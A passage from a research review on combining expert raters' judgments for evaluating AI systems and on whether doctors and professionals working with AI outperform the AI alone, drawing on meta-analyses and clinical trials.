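The simplest remedy is to let one expert decide. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain, who advises teams building AI products, recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies. He calls this expert a "benevolent dictator". For a mental health chatbot, this could be a psychologist. The expert can take advice but makes the final decision on quality, which avoids conflicting labels and endless debate. Husain accepts that a company working across several fields or cultures may need more people, and says it should then measure their agreement.

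This is good advice for a team that would otherwise have no consistent standard. But with one expert in charge, the team can no longer compare experts' ratings to find out whether its standard is unusual. If a company had put the strictest of the three psychiatrists in charge, almost every reply would have failed on boundaries, while most would have passed under the most lenient. The company could at least ask a second expert to rate a small sample, to learn which of its decisions another competent person would dispute.

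A majority vote is better at removing careless mistakes, as long as the experts make them independently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pooling several physicians' verdicts settled most of the labels. But when experts follow different schools, the result depends mainly on which school has more members on the panel. Adding a third psychiatrist with the strict view of boundaries could reverse the result, even if no one had learned anything new about patients.

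Averaging experts' scores can produce a verdict that none of them holds. Three examiners scored the Thai answer 1, 7 and 8. The average, 5.3, falls in the rules' band for "acceptable" reasoning, but one examiner had called the reasoning unusable and the other two had called it good. An AI judge can entrench such a result. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models grade the disputed answers, and none consistently gave scores as low as the strict examiner's. They count 22 models as agreeing with the majority, but the cut-off was an average score of 5, and three leading models gave the Thai answer 5.5 or 6. A developer who picks the AI judge that agrees best with the panel as a whole will tend to lose the minority view without noticing.

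In adjudication, experts first rate separately, then a panel or a senior expert settles their disagreements. This takes more time, but it can correct the instructions as well as the label. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) used early disagreements to improve its guidelines and had one legal expert resolve the rest. A Thai panel could similarly decide once how much to deduct for a missing citation, and the examiners would probably agree on most later answers of that kind. Dividing the task can also help. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts' agreement on correctness rose by 11% when they scored an answer one piece of information at a time.

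Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that the disagreement persisted after a practice session, that longer discussion might only produce conformity, and that there may be no correct answer for a panel to find. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The objection is strong for differences in values, but it goes too far on boundaries. A panel could have replaced the 1-to-5 score with the question "Does the reply remind the user that it is an AI?", which all three could answer the same way. They would still disagree about whether a reply needs the reminder, but the developer would know what they disagreed about.

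Panels can also exclude the cases they can't settle. In one part of the myeloma study, the experts agreed on 67% of the items at first, settled another 22% by adjudication and excluded the remaining 11%. This makes the test cleaner but probably easier, so a model's score may overstate how well the model handles contested cases.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Experts differ in how well they know the limits of their knowledge, and Roger Cooke's classical model measures this with a test. Analysts have used the method since the 1980s for questions such as nuclear plant safety and the danger from a volcano on Montserrat. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes the method and its record.

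The analyst first asks each expert calibration questions from the expert's own field. The analyst already knows the answers or will soon learn them. One question was how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The expert gives a middle estimate, a low value and a high value. The true answer should be below the low value only 5% of the time and above the high value only 5% of the time, so over many questions about 90% of the true answers should lie between the two.

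The expert then receives two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated ranges, and informativeness is higher when those ranges are narrower. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine into an overall score, which determines the expert's weight. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the question of interest.

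The analyst should average the experts' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6. Both experts think the number is probably outside that range, and its narrowness makes a serious disagreement look like confidence. For the salmonella question, averaging 48 experts' middle estimates gave 533, while averaging their probabilities gave a middle estimate close to the true answer of 200.

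Testing experts is worthwhile because many do badly. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data failed a standard statistical test of their accuracy. The experts also differed by more than luck would explain. The researchers randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, and in 20 of 49 studies the real panel's average accuracy was unusually high compared with the shuffled panels. If only luck separated the experts, this would be expected in two or three studies.

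The researchers also calculated weights from about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke invented the method, and it sets its weights using these same scores, so the size of the errors is a useful second check. The simple average of the experts' middle estimates had a typical error 1.65 times that of the weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their probabilities, and the weights added a smaller gain.

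The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven could each receive anything from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which calibration questions the researchers used. Writing the questions takes time and knowledge of the field, and the analyst must understand probability well.

For a medical chatbot, a developer could test physicians on past cases by asking them to estimate how likely a child with certain symptoms was to need hospital treatment. The developer could then give the most accurate physicians more influence on similar questions, which is a more rigorous version of weighting raters by topic. The method can't be used to settle whether a reply should be blunt or gentle, or whether the Thai answer deserved a 1 or an 8, because no later event will show the right answer.

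### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A developer can record every expert's verdict instead of reducing them to one. Suppose two of three physicians prefer reply A to reply B. If the data record only the majority's choice, training keeps pushing the reward model's scores for the two replies apart. If the data include all three votes, training moves the scores toward a difference of about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-thirds chance that A wins under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model learns that the choice is close.

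That alone does little for the physician who preferred B, because A still has the higher score and the chatbot must give one reply. Jafari and colleagues suggest that when disagreement is strong, the system should behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. They also point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how each rater would judge an answer. The developer must still choose which groups of raters should decide, and in what proportions, but the method makes that choice visible.

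Jafari and colleagues want experts to state their clinical philosophy before they start rating, so that developers can label each rating with the approach behind it. But experts may not be able to describe their approach accurately. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small language model could predict the scores that each of nine experts had given to AI-written business proposals. For seven of the nine, the model's predictions were less accurate when it was given the expert's stated criteria as well as a description of their background. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring rather than before, and a stronger model might have used them better. Still, it would be safer to identify an expert's school of practice from a few dozen of their ratings as well as from what they say.

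### Extension, evidence and authority

The choice among these remedies depends on why the raters' opinions count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Coyne distinguishes three models. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, they supply information that the designers lack, about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. In the authority model, they have a right to decide because they represent the people affected, even if they can't show that their decision is correct.

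| Why the raters' opinions count | Whom to ask | How to combine their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Usually one verdict, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the field | Usually one verdict, since agreement suggests that they are tracking the truth |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Percentages, because the spread of opinion is the fact of interest |
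| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | A rule that people accept as fair, such as a majority vote |

The way to resolve the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries depends on their role. If they were extending the developer's judgement, the developer should have told them whether a reply needs the reminder. If they were giving evidence about facts, the useful question would be whether reminders prevent harm, and data on patients could eventually outweigh all three opinions. If they were acting as authorities, the three psychiatrists would have little standing, however well qualified, because nobody chose them to represent the people who use chatbots.

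Coyne warns against mixing the roles carelessly. A developer that wants independent evidence shouldn't remove raters for disagreeing with its staff, and one that wants a representative decision shouldn't treat minority votes as noise. Vague instructions can also leave raters unsure which role they have. The worst case is a company that advertises its experts' independent judgement but overrules them whenever it likes, because the experts then appear partly responsible for choices they didn't control.

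Coyne recommends separate training data for separate questions, with a suitable role for each. Judging whether a dose is correct requires evidence from people who know medicine. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is mostly for the developer to decide. In Coyne's view, whether it should take a stance on a political controversy calls for representative authority, even when the question has a factual answer. These judgements can still conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that deciding how much each should count requires choosing among the same three roles again.

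### Should experts settle questions of value?

There is a good case for letting experts decide what matters as well as what is true. Professions have long worked on hard ethical questions, such as when a doctor may break a patient's confidence, that an engineer or a member of the public may never have considered. Facts and values are also hard to separate in a rating. A physician who calls a reply "safe" has judged both how likely harm is and how much risk is acceptable. Practitioners also see consequences that others miss. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists pointed out that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

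But knowing the consequences of a choice doesn't give someone the right to make it for others. A mental health chatbot's rules can harm the people who use it, and they harm some more than others. Jafari and colleagues note that strict boundaries may reduce over-reliance but also drive away people who have no other easy source of support. They argue that patients, carers and peer support workers may have relevant knowledge too. In the study of feedback on essays, teachers' ratings of individual comments overlapped little with students' reactions to them, so developers can't assume that an expert speaks for the user. If experts hold rival values, a developer that leaves a question of values to them still has to choose which experts to ask, and that choice may decide the answer.

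The case against letting experts decide seems stronger when they still disagree after seeing the same facts. Suppose psychiatrists estimate that a reminder in every reply would stop 5 in 10,000 users from relying on the chatbot too heavily, but cause 50 others to leave a conversation that was helping them. Psychiatrists are the right people to estimate those numbers and explain what each harm is like, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how many interrupted conversations to accept to prevent one case of over-reliance. A representative group of users who have heard the psychiatrists' estimates has a better claim to decide that. Because the majority could neglect the few users in the greatest danger, people who have lived through a crisis should have a guaranteed place in the group.

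## Do people and AI together usually beat the better of the two alone?

People and AI together usually do not beat the better of the two alone. In the two largest reviews of the experiments, people generally did better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is a harder test because the person with AI must also do better than the AI alone. If doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own and 83% with an AI, that is augmentation. It is also complementarity if the AI alone would have scored 78%, but if the AI alone would have scored 85%, the doctors made its answers worse. Researchers need to run the AI alone on the same cases to distinguish these situations.

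Augmentation may be all that matters where the law or ethics requires a person to decide. But *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams assume the team will beat both the person and the AI working alone, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two.

### Useful corrections and wrong overrides

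Suppose an expert and an AI separately judge the same 100 cases. Both are right on 68, only the AI is right on 17, only the expert is right on 7, and neither is right on 8. The AI alone scores 68 + 17 = 85, and the expert alone scores 68 + 7 = 75. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 68 + 17 + 7 = 92.

Now the expert sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. If she keeps every answer on which they agree, only the 24 cases with one right answer between them can change the result. She makes a useful correction when she keeps her right answer against the AI's wrong one. She makes a wrong override when she rejects the AI's right answer in favour of her own wrong one. So

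score of the pair = 85 + useful corrections - wrong overrides

She can usefully correct the AI in at most 7 cases but can wrongly override it in as many as 17. Even if she makes all 7 corrections, she can make at most 6 wrong overrides and still do better than the AI alone. She therefore has to accept the AI's answer in at least 11 of the 17 cases that only the AI got right.

This is difficult because she doesn't know which cases those are. To beat the AI, she must choose correctly in at least 18 of the 24 cases, while following the AI every time would get 17 right. Suppose she does fairly well, making 6 useful corrections and 8 wrong overrides. The pair then scores 83. A study that compared this only with her score of 75 would report a large improvement, even though the AI alone would have scored 85.

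The number of cases that only the person gets right also limits the possible gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements added just 0.4 percentage points to the AI's score. Showing people the AI's answers may make such cases even rarer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors were more similar to the model's when they had its help.

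To score more than 92, the pair would have to solve some of the 8 cases that both got wrong. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who diagnoses a malignant tumour while the AI finds no cancer. If she combines the part of the scan that the AI relied on with what she knows of the patient's history, she may realise that the tumour is benign. Working together can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In the paper's hypothetical example of 25 cases, the pair solves three that neither could solve alone, but gets two wrong that the AI alone would have got right.

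### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These supplied 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between two conditions. An experiment can supply several effect sizes if it tests more than one kind of assistance or outcome.

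To put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on the same scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M_pair - M_baseline)/SD

Here M_pair is the average score of people working with AI, M_baseline is the average score they are compared with, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the way small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose people average 80 points with an AI and 75 without, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is half a standard deviation, so g is just under 0.5. If the standard deviation were 5, the same five points would give a g of nearly 1, so g alone can't show how many more patients would get the right diagnosis.

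The pairs did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07), and this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. They did better than people alone, with a medium to large gain (g = 0.64).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger alone. When people were stronger, the pair beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI, with a g of -0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks and got both results:

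| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but arithmetic explains part of the split. When people are better than the AI, any net gain from its advice makes the pair better than either alone. When the AI is better, the gain has to be larger than the gap between them. The AI's advice helped people more with the hotel reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points), but people had started 18 points behind the AI on the hotel reviews, so the pair still did worse than the AI alone.

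The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, such as possible diagnoses, pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate favored pairs (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes, too few to rule out a true effect of zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

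### The 2026 analysis of generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers trained for a single task. The same researchers have now repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

People with generative AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18). This loss is larger than the one in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that people and AI have become worse at working together.

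The second result comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because the other experiments had no AI-alone arm. More than nine in ten of the effect sizes can't be used to test complementarity. Experiments with an AI-alone arm may also differ from the rest, for example if researchers are more likely to test an AI alone on tasks it can plausibly finish without help.

The results varied widely between experiments, so Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that went with larger or smaller effects. AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI alone was stronger than the person. Working alone, the AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two did about equally well on creative tasks. Crowd workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, and people gained more when the AI explained its answers.

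Division of labour is the moderator with the clearest practical use. When the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, the pair did better relative to both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two alone (p = 0.031). As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

These comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence by itself. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to divide.

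The newer analysis also gives less support to the idea that pairs excel when the person is stronger than the AI. In that case, augmentation and complementarity are the same thing, because a pair that beats the person also beats the better of the two. Pairs gained substantially under this condition in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer experiments they beat people by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger.

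### How far to trust an automated review

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. The researchers began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which added 15,495 records. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra read those it could find, classified 420 as qualifying, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The system repeats this cycle as new papers appear, so these figures are as of 26 October 2026.

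The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each step. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different developer, check random samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but models from different developers can make the same mistake, and 30 papers are too few to reveal rare errors.

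The complementarity result would be affected most by a few misread experiments, because it rests on only 54. When the researchers removed the eight whose results fitted worst with the others, the loss shrank from -0.35 to -0.20 but remained statistically significant. In a similar check, the gain over people alone hardly changed, falling from 0.53 to 0.45. However, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

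Comparing the pair with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance in a given experiment, and the pair then has to beat that higher score. This could make a true tie look like a small loss, though it probably matters little when one is far better than the other.

The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers in English. Since peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than today's. Newer models may give better advice, but they also raise the score the pair has to beat.

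### When complementarity is possible

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that if the AI is stronger and the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, the pair beats both if and only if the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than she replaces its right answers with wrong ones. If the person is stronger, she must rightly switch to the AI's answer more often than she wrongly switches.

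The data came from seven clinical tasks. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision, so every correction and override could be counted.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Useful corrections | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Possible bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
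| Inflamed areas of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The pairs beat both members on the last three tasks, the only ones where useful corrections outnumbered wrong overrides. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the clinicians deferred to the AI too little. On the knee scans, the radiologists kept 202 of the 223 answers that only they got right, but accepted the AI's answer in only 46 of the 284 cases that only it got right. In the other three failures, the clinicians similarly kept about 85% of the answers that only they got right, but accepted no more than about 41% of those that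 only the AI got right.

The endoscopists who examined growths in the bowel were much more willing to change their minds. They accepted the AI's answer in 827 of the 1,078 cases that only it got right, and did better overall even though they also gave up more than a third of the answers that only they got right. The seven tasks are too few to show that this willingness caused the difference in results. In five of them, including all four failures, the AI was simulated, and the spinal study used only 12 images.

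A person and an AI have more to gain from working together when they make different mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues trace such differences to one having information that the other lacks, or to the two processing the same information differently. In one of their experiments, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI. The AI had only a table of facts about each house, while the people could also see a photograph. In another, people and an AI with different strengths classified images. In both experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone.

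If a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, the second opinion adds less than it appears to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5%. If both flag it for independent reasons, the chance is 83%. But if the AI has repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will then be far too confident.

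Amin and colleagues model what happens when people always make this mistake. Their formulas can be applied to an expert whose own evidence about a case is as precise as her general knowledge of such cases, and an AI that shares two-thirds of its evidence with her. The AI's advice makes her judgments worse until its evidence is about two-thirds as precise as hers, and the AI does better alone once its evidence is about 1.1 times as precise as hers. Only between those points can the two together beat the better of them alone, and if the AI shares more than three-quarters of its evidence with her, they never can. If it shares 45%, its advice helps her however imprecise its evidence is, and the AI does better alone only when its evidence is more than about 1.5 times as precise as hers.

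In this model, a strong enough AI does better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use its advice well. An expert who allowed for the overlap correctly would always benefit from the AI and add something to it. This gives a reason to train experts, and to build AI systems that look for what experts miss. But Amin and colleagues haven't measured the overlap in any real field, so nobody can yet use the thresholds to decide when a hospital should let an AI work alone.

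People and AI do seem to make overlapping errors in practice. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is can still be sure of gaining from it if its answers have at least some known connection with the truth and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from hers. This is only a condition for augmentation, because they compare the result with the person alone. Even that condition failed in their data, because people's and language models' errors tended to go in the same direction. The correlation between them was 0.96 on forecasts of events and 0.22 on predictions of social science results, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together.

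Byun and Wilder then tried prompts designed to make the models think differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that combination, which used a prompt for contrarian reasoning on the social science predictions, using the model's answers reduced the error of the best human-only estimate by about 6%.

### Is a better score enough?

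Complementarity, where a person and an AI together beat the better of the two alone, may be too narrow a test of whether to trust their joint decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the test only measures relative performance. A poor doctor and a poor AI can pass by being slightly less bad together. No pair can pass if the AI is already perfect, even though a patient would have good reason to accept its diagnoses. The test also requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient.

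The test also doesn't measure fairness, the work involved or the size of the gain. An overall improvement can hide worse decisions for one group of patients. If an expert spends ten minutes on each of the 100 cases and raises the score from the AI's 85 to 86, that one extra right answer takes nearly 17 hours of work. It might be worth it if the extra answer saves a child with meningitis, but a missed meningitis counts the same as a missed cold in a simple tally of right answers.

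Ferrario and colleagues would still count complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, but they would also ask whether the gain lasts when someone updates the AI, whether the work meets the standards of the field, and who monitors it for errors. It is sensible to want more evidence than a good score, but a poor score still needs a response. If a hospital's doctors and AI together do worse than the AI alone, the hospital needs another reason to leave the final decision with the doctors, such as legal responsibility or fairer treatment of patients, and it should check that the arrangement achieves that aim.

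## How do doctors and other professionals with AI compare with AI alone?

Doctors now usually diagnose test cases better with an AI's help than without it. But where researchers also scored the AI alone, it generally did at least as well as the doctors using it. Many trials can't test whether a professional and an AI do better together than either does alone, because they leave out one of those three arms.

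### The 2024 trial and its successors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians using GPT-4, physicians without it, and GPT-4 alone. The researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4, and both groups could use Google and their usual medical references. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested next steps. Doctors who didn't know which group the answers came from scored them. The researchers also ran GPT-4 by itself on the cases three times.

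The median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval -4 to 8 points). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

It is unclear why the physicians gained so little from a model that did so well alone. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. Poor prompting is plausible, since nine of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had used it at most once before, while the researchers had refined their own prompt in advance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4 by giving marks for listing evidence on both sides, which a chatbot can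 do at length in seconds, whereas the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case.

Results improved when researchers changed how physicians used the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the cases and the scoring method with 70 US physicians. A facilitator showed them how to paste a whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. The model assessed the case, compared its assessment with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87% in the paper's results (90% in its abstract), and neither group's average differed significantly from the AI's.

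Easier prompting probably explains part of the improvement, but Everett and colleagues changed several things at once. They also wanted the AI's second opinion to be independent, so they instructed the model to assess each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its assessment anyway.

A newer trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Its 97 participants, about three-quarters of them kidney specialists, completed 556 case evaluations. Participants without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for participants who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

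GPT-5 rarely misled these participants, but they often rejected its good advice. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases. After an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5, they changed only 1 of 69 right answers to a wrong one. Campagner and colleagues' data showed a similar pattern in several clinical tasks.

The kidney trial also shows why researchers need a separate group without AI. Before seeing any suggestions, participants in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the other group. They may have tried less hard because they expected help, or the difference may be due to chance. Their accuracy rose by 32 points after they saw the suggestions, but it ended up only 20 points above the other group's, which is probably the fairer estimate of the gain from AI.

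In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 rare diseases from written cases, then saw a model's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again that day. Senior physicians improved from 59% to 83% and mid-career physicians from 42% to 69%, while the model alone scored 90%. The study compared physicians only with themselves, which is a reason for caution because a second attempt might have helped a little even without AI.

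The rules probably also favoured the model. Physicians couldn't look anything up, and an answer of "dystonia" counted as wrong if the disease was "primary hereditary dystonia".

| Cases | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| General medicine, GPT-4 set up to compare opinions | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
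| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37% | 77% | 58% |
| Rare orthopaedic diseases, senior doctors | 59% | 90% | 83% |
| Rare orthopaedic diseases, mid-career doctors | 42% | 90% | 69% |

The AI scored higher than the doctors in every row, so the doctors could have matched it by always accepting its answer. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 closed about a ninth of the gap between the physicians and the model. In the later trials, AI help closed between half and roughly four-fifths. The trials differ in too many ways to show exactly why the later gains were larger, but doctors clearly can gain a good deal from an AI that is better than they are. None of these trials shows that the doctors added anything to the AI's score.

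Training may help as well. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues that included a course on using AI. In that trial, physicians in a lower-middle-income country scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it.

### Explanations and live consultations

How an AI presents its advice may affect how much doctors gain from it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

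Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with only the diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues also scored GPT-4 alone. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list and only the first item counted. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may therefore have come from more accurate answers rather than better explanations. The reasoning still seemed to help after they controlled for whether GPT-4 was correct, but it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Looking only at those cases leaves out many in which an explanation could make a difference, so this check doesn't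 settle the question.

The list seemed to make wrong advice more persuasive. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis at least 63% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. These figures come from only a few cases and include mistakes the radiologists would have made without any advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate how many such mistakes would have happened anyway. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose replies came from a language model. In 140 of them, an AI assistant processed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant still ran, but the physician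 couldn't see its output.

Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant visible and 62.3% without it, after adjusting for differences between cases and physicians. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see the suggestion (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%). So most of the shared mistakes would probably have happened without the AI, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. When the suggestion was right, physicians agreed with it in 73 of the 89 consultations where they could see it (82%) and in 47 of the 73 where it was hidden (64%).

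Seeing the assistant's suggestions therefore raised physicians' agreement with them by about 17 points, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The physicians seem to have improved because the assistant was right more often than not, and there is little sign that they could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

Cusacovich and colleagues also compared the diagnoses of physicians who used the assistant with the assistant's own. They found no significant difference, but with so few consultations, either could have been much better. The assistant wasn't really working alone, since it relied on answers to questions the physician had chosen. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations, so an independent trial would be useful.

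### How experts misweigh an AI's advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why experts fail to make good use of good advice. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and it had no access to patients' histories. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

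The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the conditions for complementarity looked good. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they had information that it lacked. Clinical histories did improve the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, and they became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

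Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is automation neglect, or giving the AI's prediction too little weight. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the evidence. A radiologist's own evidence puts the odds at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The AI has independent evidence that puts them at 9 to 1, or 90%. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 3, so the correct probability is 75%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, its odds count as only 3 to 1 (the square root of 9), and she moves from 25% to only 50%.

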